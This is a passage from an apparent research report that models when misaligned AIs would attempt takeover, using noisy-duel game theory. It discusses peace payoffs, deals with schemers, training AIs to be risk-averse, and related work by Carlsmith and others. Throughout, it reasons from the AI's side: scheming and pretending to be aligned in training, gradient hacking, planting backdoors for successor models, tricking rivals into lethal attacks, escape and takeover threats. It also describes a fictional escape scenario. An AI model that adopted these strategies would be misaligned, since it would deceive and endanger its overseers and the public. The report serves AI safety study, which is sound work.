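To address power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems. If this worked, S would stop falling and humans would lose their reason to strike early. But a limit on growth is also a bargain about power, so humans would probably have to impose it before an AI was strong enough to contest it.

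Other proposals aim to reduce disagreement about who would win. They include better tests of capabilities relevant to conflict, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games. More accurate estimates should make bargaining easier, but they would not solve the commitment problem, which prevents peace in the two-round example even though both sides know all the odds.

Goldstein also wants to make peace more valuable through trade, supported by property and contract rights for AIs, and to bring AIs into democratic institutions. Other remedies would help the two sides keep a war limited. Human armies can agree to spare cities or civilians because both sides have them, but an AI may have neither. Goldstein therefore suggests creating similarities between the two sides, for example by giving AIs their own physical territory.

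Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different architectures, so that they find it hard to act together against humans. This could prevent a united attack, but it could also create rivals with incompatible goals, each with a reason to pre-empt the others. Whether two equal rivals are less dangerous than one united AI depends on the reaction factor, r. If M = 0.4 and the united AI has the same ceiling, the rivals are less dangerous only when r is below about 0.63.

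### Objections to the human duel

Humans may not know that they are in a duel. In *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty*, one player notices the opponent late, and here that player would be humans. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree on whether humans would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. Goldstein adds that many people may assume AIs will always be obedient, and so put their own chance of winning at 1. Humans who think this way will neither bargain nor act early. A failed attempt by another AI might change their minds, in which case the reaction factor partly measures how unaware they were before.

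The AI may not fit the duel model either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing arguments for expecting AIs to resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence. An AI that did not mind being shut down would have no reason to strike first, and humans who shut it down pre-emptively would lose only a useful system.

Both sides may also do better by bargaining than by fighting. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites Salib and Goldstein's argument that contract and property rights would make repeated, mutually beneficial trade possible, and Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If AIs gain enough from such a bargain, the duel model overstates the pressure to act, because it gives neither side a payoff for continued peace.

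But Mohseni also shows that a peaceful bargain can leave humans worse off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and for humans that may be very little. If AI makes resources five times as productive for humans, then in Mohseni's model they need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them would agree to that only if it would lose more than a fifth of everything it could produce if talks failed. The threat of a shutdown is one way for humans to make the AI face such a loss, so a falling S weakens their position in a negotiation as well as in a fight.

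## What an AI receives if nobody takes over

None of the duels so far gives an AI a reason not to attempt a takeover. A duellist who never fires gains nothing by it, and players get Alpern and Howard's consolation prize whether they tried and failed or never tried. But an AI that stayed under human control might do reasonably well. It might keep running, earn something it could spend, or see some of its goals met.

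The peace payoff w is what an AI that never attempts a takeover receives if no AI takes over. It is measured on a scale where the AI's own successful takeover is worth 1, and its own failed attempt or a rival's takeover is worth 0. The AI still receives w if a rival tries and fails. The results below come from adding w to the noisy common-target contest and are not from a published source.

### Three cases

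Suppose two equal AIs each have a chance of success with a ceiling of M, and that, for now, humans do not react to a failed attempt. Once one AI has tried and failed, the other has no rival left. It can wait until its chance of success reaches M and then make its own attempt, which is worth M, or it can abstain for good, which is worth w. Let B be the larger of M and w.

Before anyone has made an attempt, going first at success probability A is worth A, and letting the rival go first is worth (1 − A) · B. These are equal at

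A = B/(1 + B).

There is also the possibility that neither AI ever makes an attempt, which is worth w to each.

If M is greater than w, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium, because an AI that expected its rival to abstain would wait for its own peak and then make an attempt. B is then M, and both AIs act at M/(1 + M), as they would without a peace payoff. This can leave the AIs, too, worse off than peace would. With M = 0.3 and w = 0.25, each expects 0.23 from the contest, less than the 0.25 from peace, but neither can rely on the other to abstain.

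If M lies between w/(1 + w) and w, there are two equilibria. In one, both AIs abstain, because an AI that expects its rival to abstain does best by abstaining too. In the other, the fear equilibrium, both plan an attempt when A reaches w/(1 + w). An AI that expects its rival to make an attempt would rather go first once A passes that level, and A does pass it because M is higher. Each AI would prefer peace and acts only because it expects the other to act. If the first attempt fails, the surviving AI keeps w and makes no attempt, so the total risk of takeover is w/(1 + w).

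If M is below w/(1 + w), restraint is the only remaining outcome. An AI that abstains can expect at least (1 − M) · w whatever its rival does, and this is more than M, the most an attempt can be worth.

Restraint becomes possible at w = M and is the only outcome above w = M/(1 − M). With M = 0.3, these thresholds are 0.3 and 0.43.

| Peace payoff w, with M = 0.3 | Equilibria | Success probability at the first attempt | Total risk of takeover |
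|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Contest only | 0.23 | 46% |
| 0.35 | Restraint or fear | No attempt, or 0.26 | 0% or 26% |
| 0.45 | Restraint only | No attempt | 0% |

A lone AI would abstain at w = 0.3, so the extra 0.13 is what it takes to remove each AI's fear of the other. This extra amount depends heavily on M. It is only about 0.0001 when M = 0.01, but the AIs need a total peace payoff of 0.67 when M = 0.4, and peace would have to be as good as ruling the world when M = 0.5.

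The two limits are the same for any number of equal AIs. When w is above M/(1 − M), two AIs left after a failure would abstain, so three AIs have no reason to pre-empt one another, and the same reasoning extends to four or more. The limits also hold when failures are hidden. Between the limits, the risk of takeover in the fear equilibrium rises with the number of AIs. With w = 0.35 and ten AIs, it is 76%, almost as high as the 81% if the AIs had no peace payoff.

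The model does not determine which equilibrium the AIs would play when both exist. Each AI does better under restraint, so AIs that could reassure each other would probably choose it. Here humans benefit from trust between the AIs, whereas they benefited from distrust in the contest without a peace payoff.

### When humans punish the bystander

After a failed takeover, humans might well shut down every similar system, including bystanders that had done nothing. A bystander would then lose w and could gain only by attempting its own takeover against tighter defences. This is the previous section's contest with reaction factor r, so fear again sets in at rM/(1 + rM), which doesn't depend on w. If the reaction doesn't help the bystander (r is at most 1), this threshold is always below M, so the fear equilibrium exists however large w is. With M = 0.3, r = 0.2 and w = 0.9, two AIs in that equilibrium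 would act at a success probability of about 0.06. Each would expect to gain 0.06 instead of 0.9, and humans would face an avoidable 11% risk of takeover. Restraint is still an equilibrium, but an AI would no longer hold back if it suspected that the other was about to act.

After a failed takeover attempt, humans can tighten security without taking away the peace payoff, and this combination works better than either measure alone. Suppose M = 0.3 and w = 0.2, which is too low to keep the AIs from attempting a takeover. If humans don't react to a failed attempt, the total risk is 46%. If the bystander's chance of success is halved after a failure and it also loses w, the risk is 26%. If its chance is halved but it keeps w, the bystander abstains because it prefers 0.2 to a 0.15 chance of winning. The first AI then acts when its chance of success is 0.17, so the total risk is 17%.

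This is hard to do in practice, because humans who had just stopped one AI might not know whether others had helped it, and they could reasonably decide to switch off anything they did not understand. If a bystander expected to keep only half its payoff, w would have to be above 0.86, instead of 0.43, for fear to disappear.

### Deals with early schemers

Humans could raise w by paying AIs to cooperate. Tom Davidson's 2023 proposal *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* is an early version of this idea. Humans would pay after the transition to very advanced AI, when it would be easy to check an AI's past conduct and inexpensive to reward it.

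*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes such a deal in more detail. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its goals and acts strategically. The company would donate money to a foundation, to be spent on the AI's interests, and in return the AI would help make later systems safe. It might demonstrate its own misalignment, stop sabotaging research, or disclose security flaws and the signals it uses to collude with other copies of itself. Once humans had verified some of this help, the AI could spend part of the money on anything harmless. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

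The AIs most likely to accept a deal are those with poor alternatives. Redwood Research concentrates on AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, including through a successor. In the model, a 1% chance corresponds to M = 0.01, so even an AI that valued resources linearly would abstain in return for slightly more than 1% of what a takeover would bring. The AI would also have to trust humans not to lie elaborately about the deal, and it would have to want something that humans could provide and would not find abhorrent.

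Such an AI would soon be obsolete, so its other chances of getting what it wants depend on its successors. Redwood Research considers three possibilities. A successor might happen to share its goals, but this wouldn't help an AI that cares about itself, and developers could vary the training to make shared goals less likely. A successor might reward it for past help, but the two cannot agree on anything in advance. Or the AI might secretly shape its successor's training, but it would then have to solve the alignment problem that its own developers had failed to solve, while hiding its work and with less feedback than they had.

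Humans have an advantage over the later AI in bidding for the early AI's help, because they already exist and can negotiate. The early AI also has a reason to do the work well, since it collects w only if no later AI takes over. Suppose humans promise it something it values at 0.05, and a later AI has a 50% chance of taking over. The promise then has an expected value of 0.025, which rises to 0.035 if the early AI's help lowers that chance to 30%. This incentive could make the deal hold even when humans can't check the work for years.

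A deal with one AI still helps if its rival refuses. Suppose both AIs' chances of success have a ceiling of 0.3, and only one has accepted a deal, at w = 0.35. That AI would pre-empt once its chance of success reached 0.26, so its rival acts just before then. If the rival fails, the AI with the deal abstains. The total risk is 26%, compared with 46% if neither had a deal. With w = 0.5, the risk is slightly higher, at 30%, because the AI with the deal would no longer pre-empt and its rival could safely wait until its chance of success reached the ceiling.

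### How risk aversion lowers the price

As M rises, humans have to offer an AI more to make a deal. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a misaligned AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To make a deal more attractive to it than rebellion, humans would have to offer more than half the universe. Besides requiring humans to give up that much, the deal might help the AI seize the rest, and the AI would probably not believe the offer.

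A risk-averse AI gains less utility from each additional unit of resources, so a modest share can be worth a large fraction of what a successful takeover is worth. Under square-root utility, for example, 1% of the resources a takeover would bring is worth √0.01 = 0.1. A given payment therefore produces a much higher w, while the success probability M doesn't change because success still counts as 1 and failure as 0.

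Forethought recommends a stronger form called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. If x is the AI's wealth in dollars, its utility in the main example is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x).

This never exceeds 1, however large x is. The table applies the two limits for M = 0.3 to all three attitudes, for an AI that is certain humans will pay and that would otherwise have nothing.

| Attitude to resources | Payment at which restraint is possible (w = 0.3) | Payment above which restraint is the only outcome (w = 0.43) |
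|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30% of what a takeover would bring | 43% |
| Square root | 9% | 18% |
| CARA, as above | $36 | $56 |

Square-root utility reduces the share the AI must be promised to keep the peace, but 9% of everything is still an enormous promise. This utility function is a form of constant relative risk aversion, which Forethought rejects partly because such utility need not have an upper limit, so a large enough prize could always tempt the AI. Another advantage of constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is that the AI does not become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. Trainers can also tell which gamble it should choose without knowing what else it owns.

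An AI that was too risk-averse would steal $10 with 99% certainty instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. A much less risk-averse AI could still be worth paying to cooperate. Forethought calculates that if the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the price of cooperation in its main example would rise from $394 to about $3.94 million, or from 10 cents a day to roughly $1,000. That might still be less than the AI's work would be worth.

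The $394 price is for an AI that sees a 50% chance of successful rebellion and a 51% chance that humans will honour the deal. If the AI thinks humans will pay with probability q, its peace payoff is w = q · u(x). After a few hundred dollars, u(x) is nearly 1, so a larger offer adds almost nothing and w can't exceed q. Forethought therefore finds that some deal is possible whenever the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling.

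With two rivals, this condition makes restraint possible but not certain. In the $394 example, M = 0.5 and w is just above 0.5, so each AI would abstain if it were alone. But if each expected the other to move, both would act at about 0.33, and no payment could remove that equilibrium. Ruling out this kind of equilibrium requires q to be above M/(1 − M), or 0.43 when M = 0.3. Companies dealing with several AIs therefore need more credibility than they would with one.

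Risk aversion also makes it harder for a rival to recruit the AI. Forethought considers a rival, human or AI, that tries to outbid the developer. If the AI thinks the developer's $394 has a 51% chance of being paid and the rival's offer has at most a 50% chance, it prefers the developer's offer even if the rival offers the whole universe.

None of this works on an AI that is nearly certain to succeed at a takeover. Forethought accepts that such an AI would rebel, and hopes that earlier, weaker AIs would by then have done enough safety research to prevent it from being misaligned.

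### Would an AI believe the promise?

An AI has good reasons to doubt an offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that developers control most of what an AI sees. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) adds that researchers routinely test AIs in invented situations, so a genuine offer may look like another test. Alexa Pan, who studies deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment.

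Even an AI that believed the offer was sincere might doubt that humans would still honor it years later. Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle is making the commitment credible. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot sue if humans break their promise. Humans can offer more to make up for this doubt, but a very high offer may itself be hard to believe.

The size of that compensation depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose M = 0.3 and the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will provide the compensation. For restraint to be possible, an AI with linear utility then needs 60% of everything, instead of the 30% it would need if it were certain of receiving it. An AI with square-root utility needs 36% instead of 9%, because halving the probability quadruples the share it needs. An AI with CARA utility needs $92 instead of $36.

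The most direct reply is to pay AIs now, in small, verifiable deals. Forethought argues that low prices help because companies can build a long record of paying, and a capable AI will see that companies would gain little by cheating. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* recommends that companies state in advance when they will be honest with AIs. If they do so early, public discussion of the policy may enter later models' training data and could give those models evidence that the policy is real.

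A foundation with independent trustees would help too, because the AI would mainly have to trust the trustees and not the company. It could also protect AIs that had no part in an incident. If the money were in escrow and the trustees stored the AI's weights, the numerical settings that make up the model, a company that shut down all its AIs after an incident would delay the payment but not necessarily cancel it. An AI willing to wait would therefore keep much of w despite the shutdown.

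These measures should raise q, but by an unknown amount. A company could fake some of the evidence, and a company known to have broken a promise to an AI could lower AIs' trust in all other companies.

### Would it reveal itself?

An AI that admits to misalignment takes a risk that humans don't share. Redwood Research notes that humans may learn the AI's secrets during the negotiation, while the AI forgets the conversation. Its developers might then retrain it or never deploy it. The law professor Peter Salib similarly told Transformer that an AI that confesses may lose its place in the cooperative future the deal was meant to offer.

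However, a company can reward restraint without requiring a confession. Forethought proposes a wage for every AI that follows instructions and isn't caught doing anything suspicious. A misaligned AI could collect this wage without revealing that it is misaligned, and the company would still have raised the AI's w. The company could pay separately for a confession, offering enough to cover what the AI expects to lose by confessing. Redwood Research suggests that companies regularly ask their AIs about deals and promise to compensate them for anything they disclose while negotiating.

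Paying for confessions could also backfire. Transformer gives the hypothetical example of a standing offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which might give an AI a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Paying for a single disclosure, or for revealing flaws that already existed, would weaken this incentive.

According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads model welfare work at the AI company Anthropic, tested how a model responds to an actual offer. They gave an older model, Claude 3 Opus, the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving its trainers. Some versions of the offer included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take the model's objection to Fish. So the model responded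 to an alternative, but the result doesn't let anyone set w by choosing a sum of money.

### Can training make an AI risk-averse?

Developers can safely train an AI on choices about small sums, but they need it to be cautious when it could gain control of the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution carries over from low stakes to high ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe "cooperate" option in 2% of questions with astronomical stakes before training, and in about 70% after training on low-stakes examples. Other methods reached 52% and 39%.

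That is a large change, but Zhang and colleagues do not consider it reliable enough for a failsafe. The remaining 30% is more serious because takeover opportunities may recur. An AI that refused each one independently with probability 0.7 would refuse three in a row only about a third of the time.

Training a general disposition may carry over better than training on examples. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they were always given such a description. When the question format changed, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on examples. On the two Gemma models, example-based training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model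 also became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted.

As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. An AI that cares mostly about the near future would place little value on money held in escrow for years under a deal, so the same training that raises w for prompt payments could lower it for deferred ones. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for humans to buy an AI's cooperation by satisfying them.

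Ordinary training already affects language models' attitudes to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them systematically more risk-averse in economic tasks.

None of these experiments involved an AI that was known to be scheming. A schemer that understood its training could pretend to be cautious about small sums and then gamble when it had a real chance to take over. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple and quick to learn, so developers might instil it before an AI is capable of scheming. It adds that developers have room for error, since an AI with entirely the wrong goals would still be safe to bargain with if it pursued them cautiously. The first reply is a conjecture about the order in which AIs learn things, which the experiments so far do not test. The second is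 stronger, because the deal only requires the AI to prefer the payment on offer to the takeover opportunities it actually gets, and many degrees of risk aversion would produce that preference.

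## Models of strike timing written about AI

Writers on AI have often asked whether a misaligned AI would attempt a takeover early or wait, but nobody appears to have applied the noisy or silent duel directly to that question. Most existing models consider a single AI whose chance of success grows over time, but which faces risks such as new rivals, retraining or shutdown while it waits. The AI waits as long as the gain outweighs the risk. In a duel, the risk of waiting depends on when the rival plans to act, so both sides' plans have to be solved for together.

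### A growing crowd of rivals

An informal model from the online debate about AI risk gives an AI a probability P(t) of defeating humanity if it attacks at time t. All the misaligned AIs then fight one another, because their goals are incompatible, and each has the same chance of winning. If there are N(t) of them, the attacker's overall chance is

P(t)/N(t).

This report calls this the crowding model. N(t) is an effective number of AIs. It grows more slowly than the actual number if early AIs have a head start, and faster if later ones are stronger. A new version of the same AI also counts as a rival, since its developers may have changed its goal. The AI's only choice is when to attack.

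Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by 50% a year. The AI's overall chance then rises by a third each year, so it waits. After 6.6 years P reaches 100%, and from then on waiting only adds rivals, so the AI attacks. There are about 15 AIs by then, and its overall chance is about 7%. A faster but riskier plan can be better. If the AI had a plan whose chance of success also started at 1% but tripled every year up to a maximum of 50%, the plan would reach that maximum after 3.6 years. There would be about four AIs by then, for an overall chance of about 12%.

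If the growth rates are swapped, so that P grows by 50% a year and N doubles, the overall chance falls by a quarter every year. The AI then does best to attack at once, even though its odds are only 1%. It would do the same if it started at 10% or at 0.001%, because the best time to attack depends only on the growth rates. The AIs with the most reason to attack early are therefore those that improve slowly. If most AIs were like this, humans would see a steady stream of attacks with almost no chance of success.

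Such an AI might try to slow the growth in the number of competing AIs, for example by tricking one of them into an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people, so that frightened humans restrict new systems. Suppose this halves the AI's own chance of success but cuts the growth of N from 100% to 20% a year. If the scheme takes three years, the AI's overall chance first drops to 0.2% and then climbs to about 2% by year 13, twice the chance from an immediate attack. If it takes six years, the overall chance never exceeds about 0.4%, so the AI would have done better to attack at the start.

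### Letting the rivals respond

The crowding model solves for one AI's best strike date, treating N(t) as a fixed trend that no one's actions affect. The formula leaves out the rivals' own plans to attack. The model includes no test of whether the chosen date would still be best if every other AI had made the same calculation, so the result is not an equilibrium.

This matters most when the number of AIs is constant. Dividing P(t) by a constant lowers the AI's chances by the same proportion at every date, so the number of rivals doesn't affect its best date. In a noisy duel among n equal AIs, by contrast, the first attempt comes when the success probability reaches 1/n. The table applies both models to a success probability that starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%.

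| Equal AIs | Crowding model: date and odds of the attack | Noisy duel: date and odds of the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years, 100% | 5.6 years, 50% |
| 5 | 6.6 years, 100% | 4.3 years, 20% |
| 10 | 6.6 years, 100% | 3.3 years, 10% |
| 100 | 6.6 years, 100% | at once, 1% |

If the number of AIs grows by 50% a year from a single AI, there are five after about four years, and the duel's threshold of 20% is reached at 4.3 years. That date ignores later rivals, which would make waiting less valuable, so the first attempt would probably come even earlier. In the crowding model, the AI still waits 6.6 years.

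The models also differ on what an AI gains by defeating humanity. In the duel, it shuts out its rivals, whereas in the crowding model it only starts another war, in which it has no advantage over AIs that stood aside. An AI in the crowding model would therefore do better to let a rival take the risk of attacking humans first.

To see how much this matters, take two equal AIs whose failures are visible, and let s be the probability that the AI that defeats humanity also wins the war that follows. An AI that goes first at success probability A expects A · s. If it lets its rival go first, it expects A · (1 − s) + (1 − A) · M, where M is its ceiling. These are equal when

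A = M/(M + 2s − 1).

If s = 1, this is the noisy-duel threshold, which is 0.5 when M = 1. If s = 0.75, the threshold rises to 0.67. If s = 0.5, as in the crowding model, neither AI wants to go first until success is certain. So if the AIs in the crowding model could respond to one another, they would tend to wait, and only the arrival of new rivals would push them to attack early.

The discussion around the model considers AIs that respond to each other, but separately from the formula. Suppose two AIs each have a 50% chance of final victory if both wait. If only one strikes the other early, its chance is 51% and its victim's is 10%. If both strike, each has a 20% chance. Each AI does better by striking whatever the other does, so both strike, which leaves each with a 20% chance instead of 50%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests that alliances between such AIs would be short-lived.

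In another version, a successful takeover would end human control and destroy the other AIs. Those AIs would therefore help humans stop whichever AI was closest to success, so being ahead would lower an AI's chances. The duel models leave this out because a player's success curve doesn't depend on whether its rivals resist.

Critics of the crowding model reply that AIs with incompatible goals could agree to divide the world according to their relative power. Such an agreement would depend largely on whether the AIs could verify each other's intentions, which humans find hard to do.

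### When training changes the AI's goal

An AI may have reason to hurry even without a rival. The essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers an AI that is still in training and has a goal its developers never intended. Further training might replace that goal with another strange one. Humans would hardly care, but the AI would lose almost everything it wanted. Its developers might also apply new alignment techniques or replace the model with a better one. The essay suggests that the AI would weigh this "goal decay" against the better odds of a successful takeover if it waited, which implies a best time to act.

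The essay has no formula, but a simple example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the AI's chance of success rises steadily from 0 to 100% over ten years, while the value it would get from a takeover decays at a constant rate. If that rate is 20% a year, the AI does best to act after five years, with a 50% chance of success. If it is 50% a year, the AI does best to act after two years, with a 20% chance.

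Expected retraining is mathematically similar to the contest whose opening may close at any moment, but the risk to humans differs because an AI with a new goal may be just as dangerous. Suppose two equal AIs are in a noisy duel with a ceiling of 1, and each expects an imminent retraining after which it would pursue a goal that its present self values half as much. Going second is then worth half as much, so the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A human reaction that halved the second AI's chances would lower the threshold by the same amount, but it would also cut the total risk to 67%. With retraining, the total risk stays at 100%, because if the first AI fails, the retrained AI can still wait until it is certain to succeed.

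The essay's main prediction is that the first takeover attempt may come from a weaker AI than people expect. It suggests that a "minimum viable takeover AI" could be superhuman at some tasks but below human level at many others. It would need to recognise that a takeover served its goal and be confident enough to try. Because the AI would still have many weaknesses, defences that a more capable AI would foresee might stop it.

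That prediction fails if the AI learns to protect its goal before it is strong enough to attempt a takeover. It might do this by gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training to keep its goal intact. If that succeeded, the AI would no longer face the pressure from training. The AI might also accept small changes to its goal, but this is risky because each change may look minor to a version that has already accepted the previous ones.

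A company might also abandon the project for business reasons. According to the essay, this risk is probably smaller than the risk from training, but the AI can do less about it. It would matter most to an AI that was already very likely to succeed. If the annual risk of cancellation were 2%, an AI with a 97% chance of success would not wait a year to reach 98%, because the risk of cancellation would lower its overall chance to about 96%.

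A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* objects that an AI much weaker than the rest of the world would first try other ways to get what it wants, such as trade, legal rights or open persuasion. The author finds this sensible and admits missing some of its implications. In the usual story, takeover is attractive because it is likely to succeed, so it is much less attractive to an AI that would probably fail. In duel terms, the objection is that weak AIs have a substantial peace payoff.

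Other readers discuss whether such an AI would time its attempt well. One expects some AIs to act too early and others to wait too long. Another replies that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational. The first answers that it might still reason badly about its own future selves, since its training may not have selected for that skill. If so, attempts would fall on both sides of any threshold that a duel model predicts, and humans would see the premature ones first.

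### Whether waiting ever pays off

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) covers the same trade-off at greater length. Carlsmith examines whether advanced AIs would perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He estimates the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed AI somewhat above human level that developers train with standard methods. Here the AI chooses whether to play along with training at all. If it doesn't, it may pursue its goal openly, without attempting a takeover, and let training change it.

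Pretending to be aligned makes sense for a misaligned AI only if something that shares its goal eventually gains power. Carlsmith imagines that GPT-6 has no chance of escaping, but that GPT-8 will be able to escape two years later. GPT-6 might preserve its goal through training by behaving well, but this helps only if GPT-8 ends up with a similar goal.

Several other things can reduce the value of waiting. Escape or takeover may be unlikely to succeed for any AI. An AI that cares only about the next six months won't wait for an opportunity a year away. An AI at a second-tier company might expect a general AI uprising in a few years, but also expect so many AIs to be competing for power by then that it would get little or none.

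Carlsmith gives no formula for combining these discounts, but if they are independent, they multiply. Suppose an AI's goal has a 50% chance of surviving, an AI with that goal then has a 50% chance of escaping, and a takeover would succeed 40% of the time and bring a quarter of the power. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 2.5% of a complete takeover. An immediate attempt with a 3% chance of complete success would be better, so a few moderate doubts about the future can make an attempt that will probably fail look reasonable.

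The same doubts could also lead an AI to give up on takeover. Carlsmith compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that mainly wants there to be at least one. The first might forgo a dozen paperclips now for a tiny chance at 10^70 later, while the second would rather make its dozen now. The second AI can get its peace payoff immediately, whereas the AI in the earlier peace model gets its payoff only if no rival takes over.

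Carlsmith also gives reasons why goal decay might matter less than it seems. If training turned a paperclip maximiser into a maximiser of blue paperclips, the successor would still make paperclips, and the original would lose only the resources spent on paint. An AI might also accept some change to its goal because open resistance would lead to more. Carlsmith is unsure how large the changes would be, and can easily imagine strong training pressure replacing the goal entirely.

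An early AI might also help a later one instead of making its own attempt. GPT-6 could hide a backdoor in its developer's code for GPT-8 to use, and hope that GPT-8 would share power in return. GPT-6 would have to predict whether GPT-8 would do so. A duel between independent players cannot represent this kind of cooperation, in which early AIs could raise the success curves of later ones during a period without any attempts.

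### When takeover always succeeds

In Saklakov's model, where takeover always succeeds but reduces the AI's reward by a fixed amount, the AI either confronts humans at once or never does. Waiting earns it a little more reward but also exposes it to shutdown for longer. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the AI's odds of success improved over time.

What the model does provide is a measure of how patient an AI must be for takeover to appeal to it. If takeover costs nothing and humans shut the AI down with probability p at each step, the AI prefers takeover when its discount factor, the value it puts on the next step's reward relative to this one's, exceeds

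(1 − √p)/(1 − p).

With p = 1%, this is about 0.91. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not take over even if doing so carried no penalty and it faced a 50% risk of shutdown at every step. With a factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would accept a penalty of up to about 3.7 steps' worth of reward to take over.

Timing matters again once an attempt can fail. In the earlier example with a 1% risk of shutdown per step, a successful takeover is worth 99. If success involves no losses and failure leaves the AI with nothing, acting now with a 60% chance of success is worth 59.4. The AI should wait one more step if its chance would rise to at least 60.2%. If its chance were already 90%, it would need a rise to at least 90.8%. A lone AI that improves quickly would therefore tolerate a real risk of shutdown for a while and act once its progress slowed.

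The paper discusses rival AIs only as a conjecture. Saklakov suggests that a single AI with nothing to lose from a takeover could destabilise a world with several AIs, and that one misaligned AI might confront humans early to get ahead of another. The duel solves the second of these problems, but the paper leaves the equilibrium for future work.

### Developers racing to deploy

The players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* respond to each other, but they are two developers (companies or countries), not AIs. Each chooses when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. More time for safety research raises the probability π that the system is aligned. If it is misaligned, both developers suffer the same loss D.

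Let V be the value of aligned AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to the developer that comes second. The first to deploy expects

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the second expects

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The shared loss drops out of the comparison, so each developer wants to go first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). But deployment has a positive expected value for the developer only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

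For example, let I = 1, S = 0, π = 0.8 and D = 20. The developers race once AGI is worth 1.25, although deploying it isn't worthwhile until AGI is worth 6.25. If D rises to 100, the threshold for deployment rises to 26.25, while the threshold for racing stays at 1.25. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back can avoid the catastrophe, so a larger D does make it more reluctant to strike.

The race gets worse if each developer thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has 75%. With D = 20, both would then deploy AGI of any positive value, because each sees deploying as the way to prevent a more dangerous deployment. Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. If both systems are equally safe, giving the second developer 44% of the value would eliminate the suicide region in this example.

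In the noisy duel, the size of the stakes doesn't affect the timing either, provided both success curves rise to 1. But unlike a duellist, a developer gains nothing from its rival's failure, which ruins them both, so it has no reason to hold back in the hope that its rival will fail first.

The AIs make no choices in this model. Chance determines whether a system is misaligned, and a misaligned system causes disaster immediately. The duel begins when a misaligned AI is deployed, and the AI must then choose when to attempt a takeover. The two models could be combined. A race that cuts safety research short would probably release more misaligned AIs of similar strength, and in the duel each additional rival lowers the success probability at which the first attempt occurs.

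### AIs that threaten and bargain

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It is set mostly in 2027, though the group does not present that year as its median forecast for superhuman AI. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, escapes after the US government orders its shutdown. It works with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese AI, and the two gain influence over several countries' weapons.

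By late November the misaligned AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. Waiting would bring them more resources, but the United States has far more computing power and would soon use it to make its own aligned AI, Elara-3, much more capable than they are. They therefore decide to act, by pushing countries towards a war that might cripple society's defences. This fits what a duel model predicts for an AI whose chance of success is low but near its peak and about to fall.

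The scenario then departs from the duel, because an AI can also use a 10% chance of takeover as a threat. An Iranian drone swarm hits a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to Elara-3's developer. The United States retaliates but avoids further escalation, and the two AIs decide that a large enough war is unlikely. They offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter for the United States and its allies, along with control of Earth.

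These terms are very generous to AIs that would probably lose a war. If Elara-3's side had a 90% chance of winning and cared only about its expected share of space, it should accept a quarter of space only if war would destroy at least 72% of what could be won. In the scenario, the parties agree to these terms because they have different values. Elara-3 is risk-averse and wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause, while the other two are closer to risk-neutral and care little about Earth.

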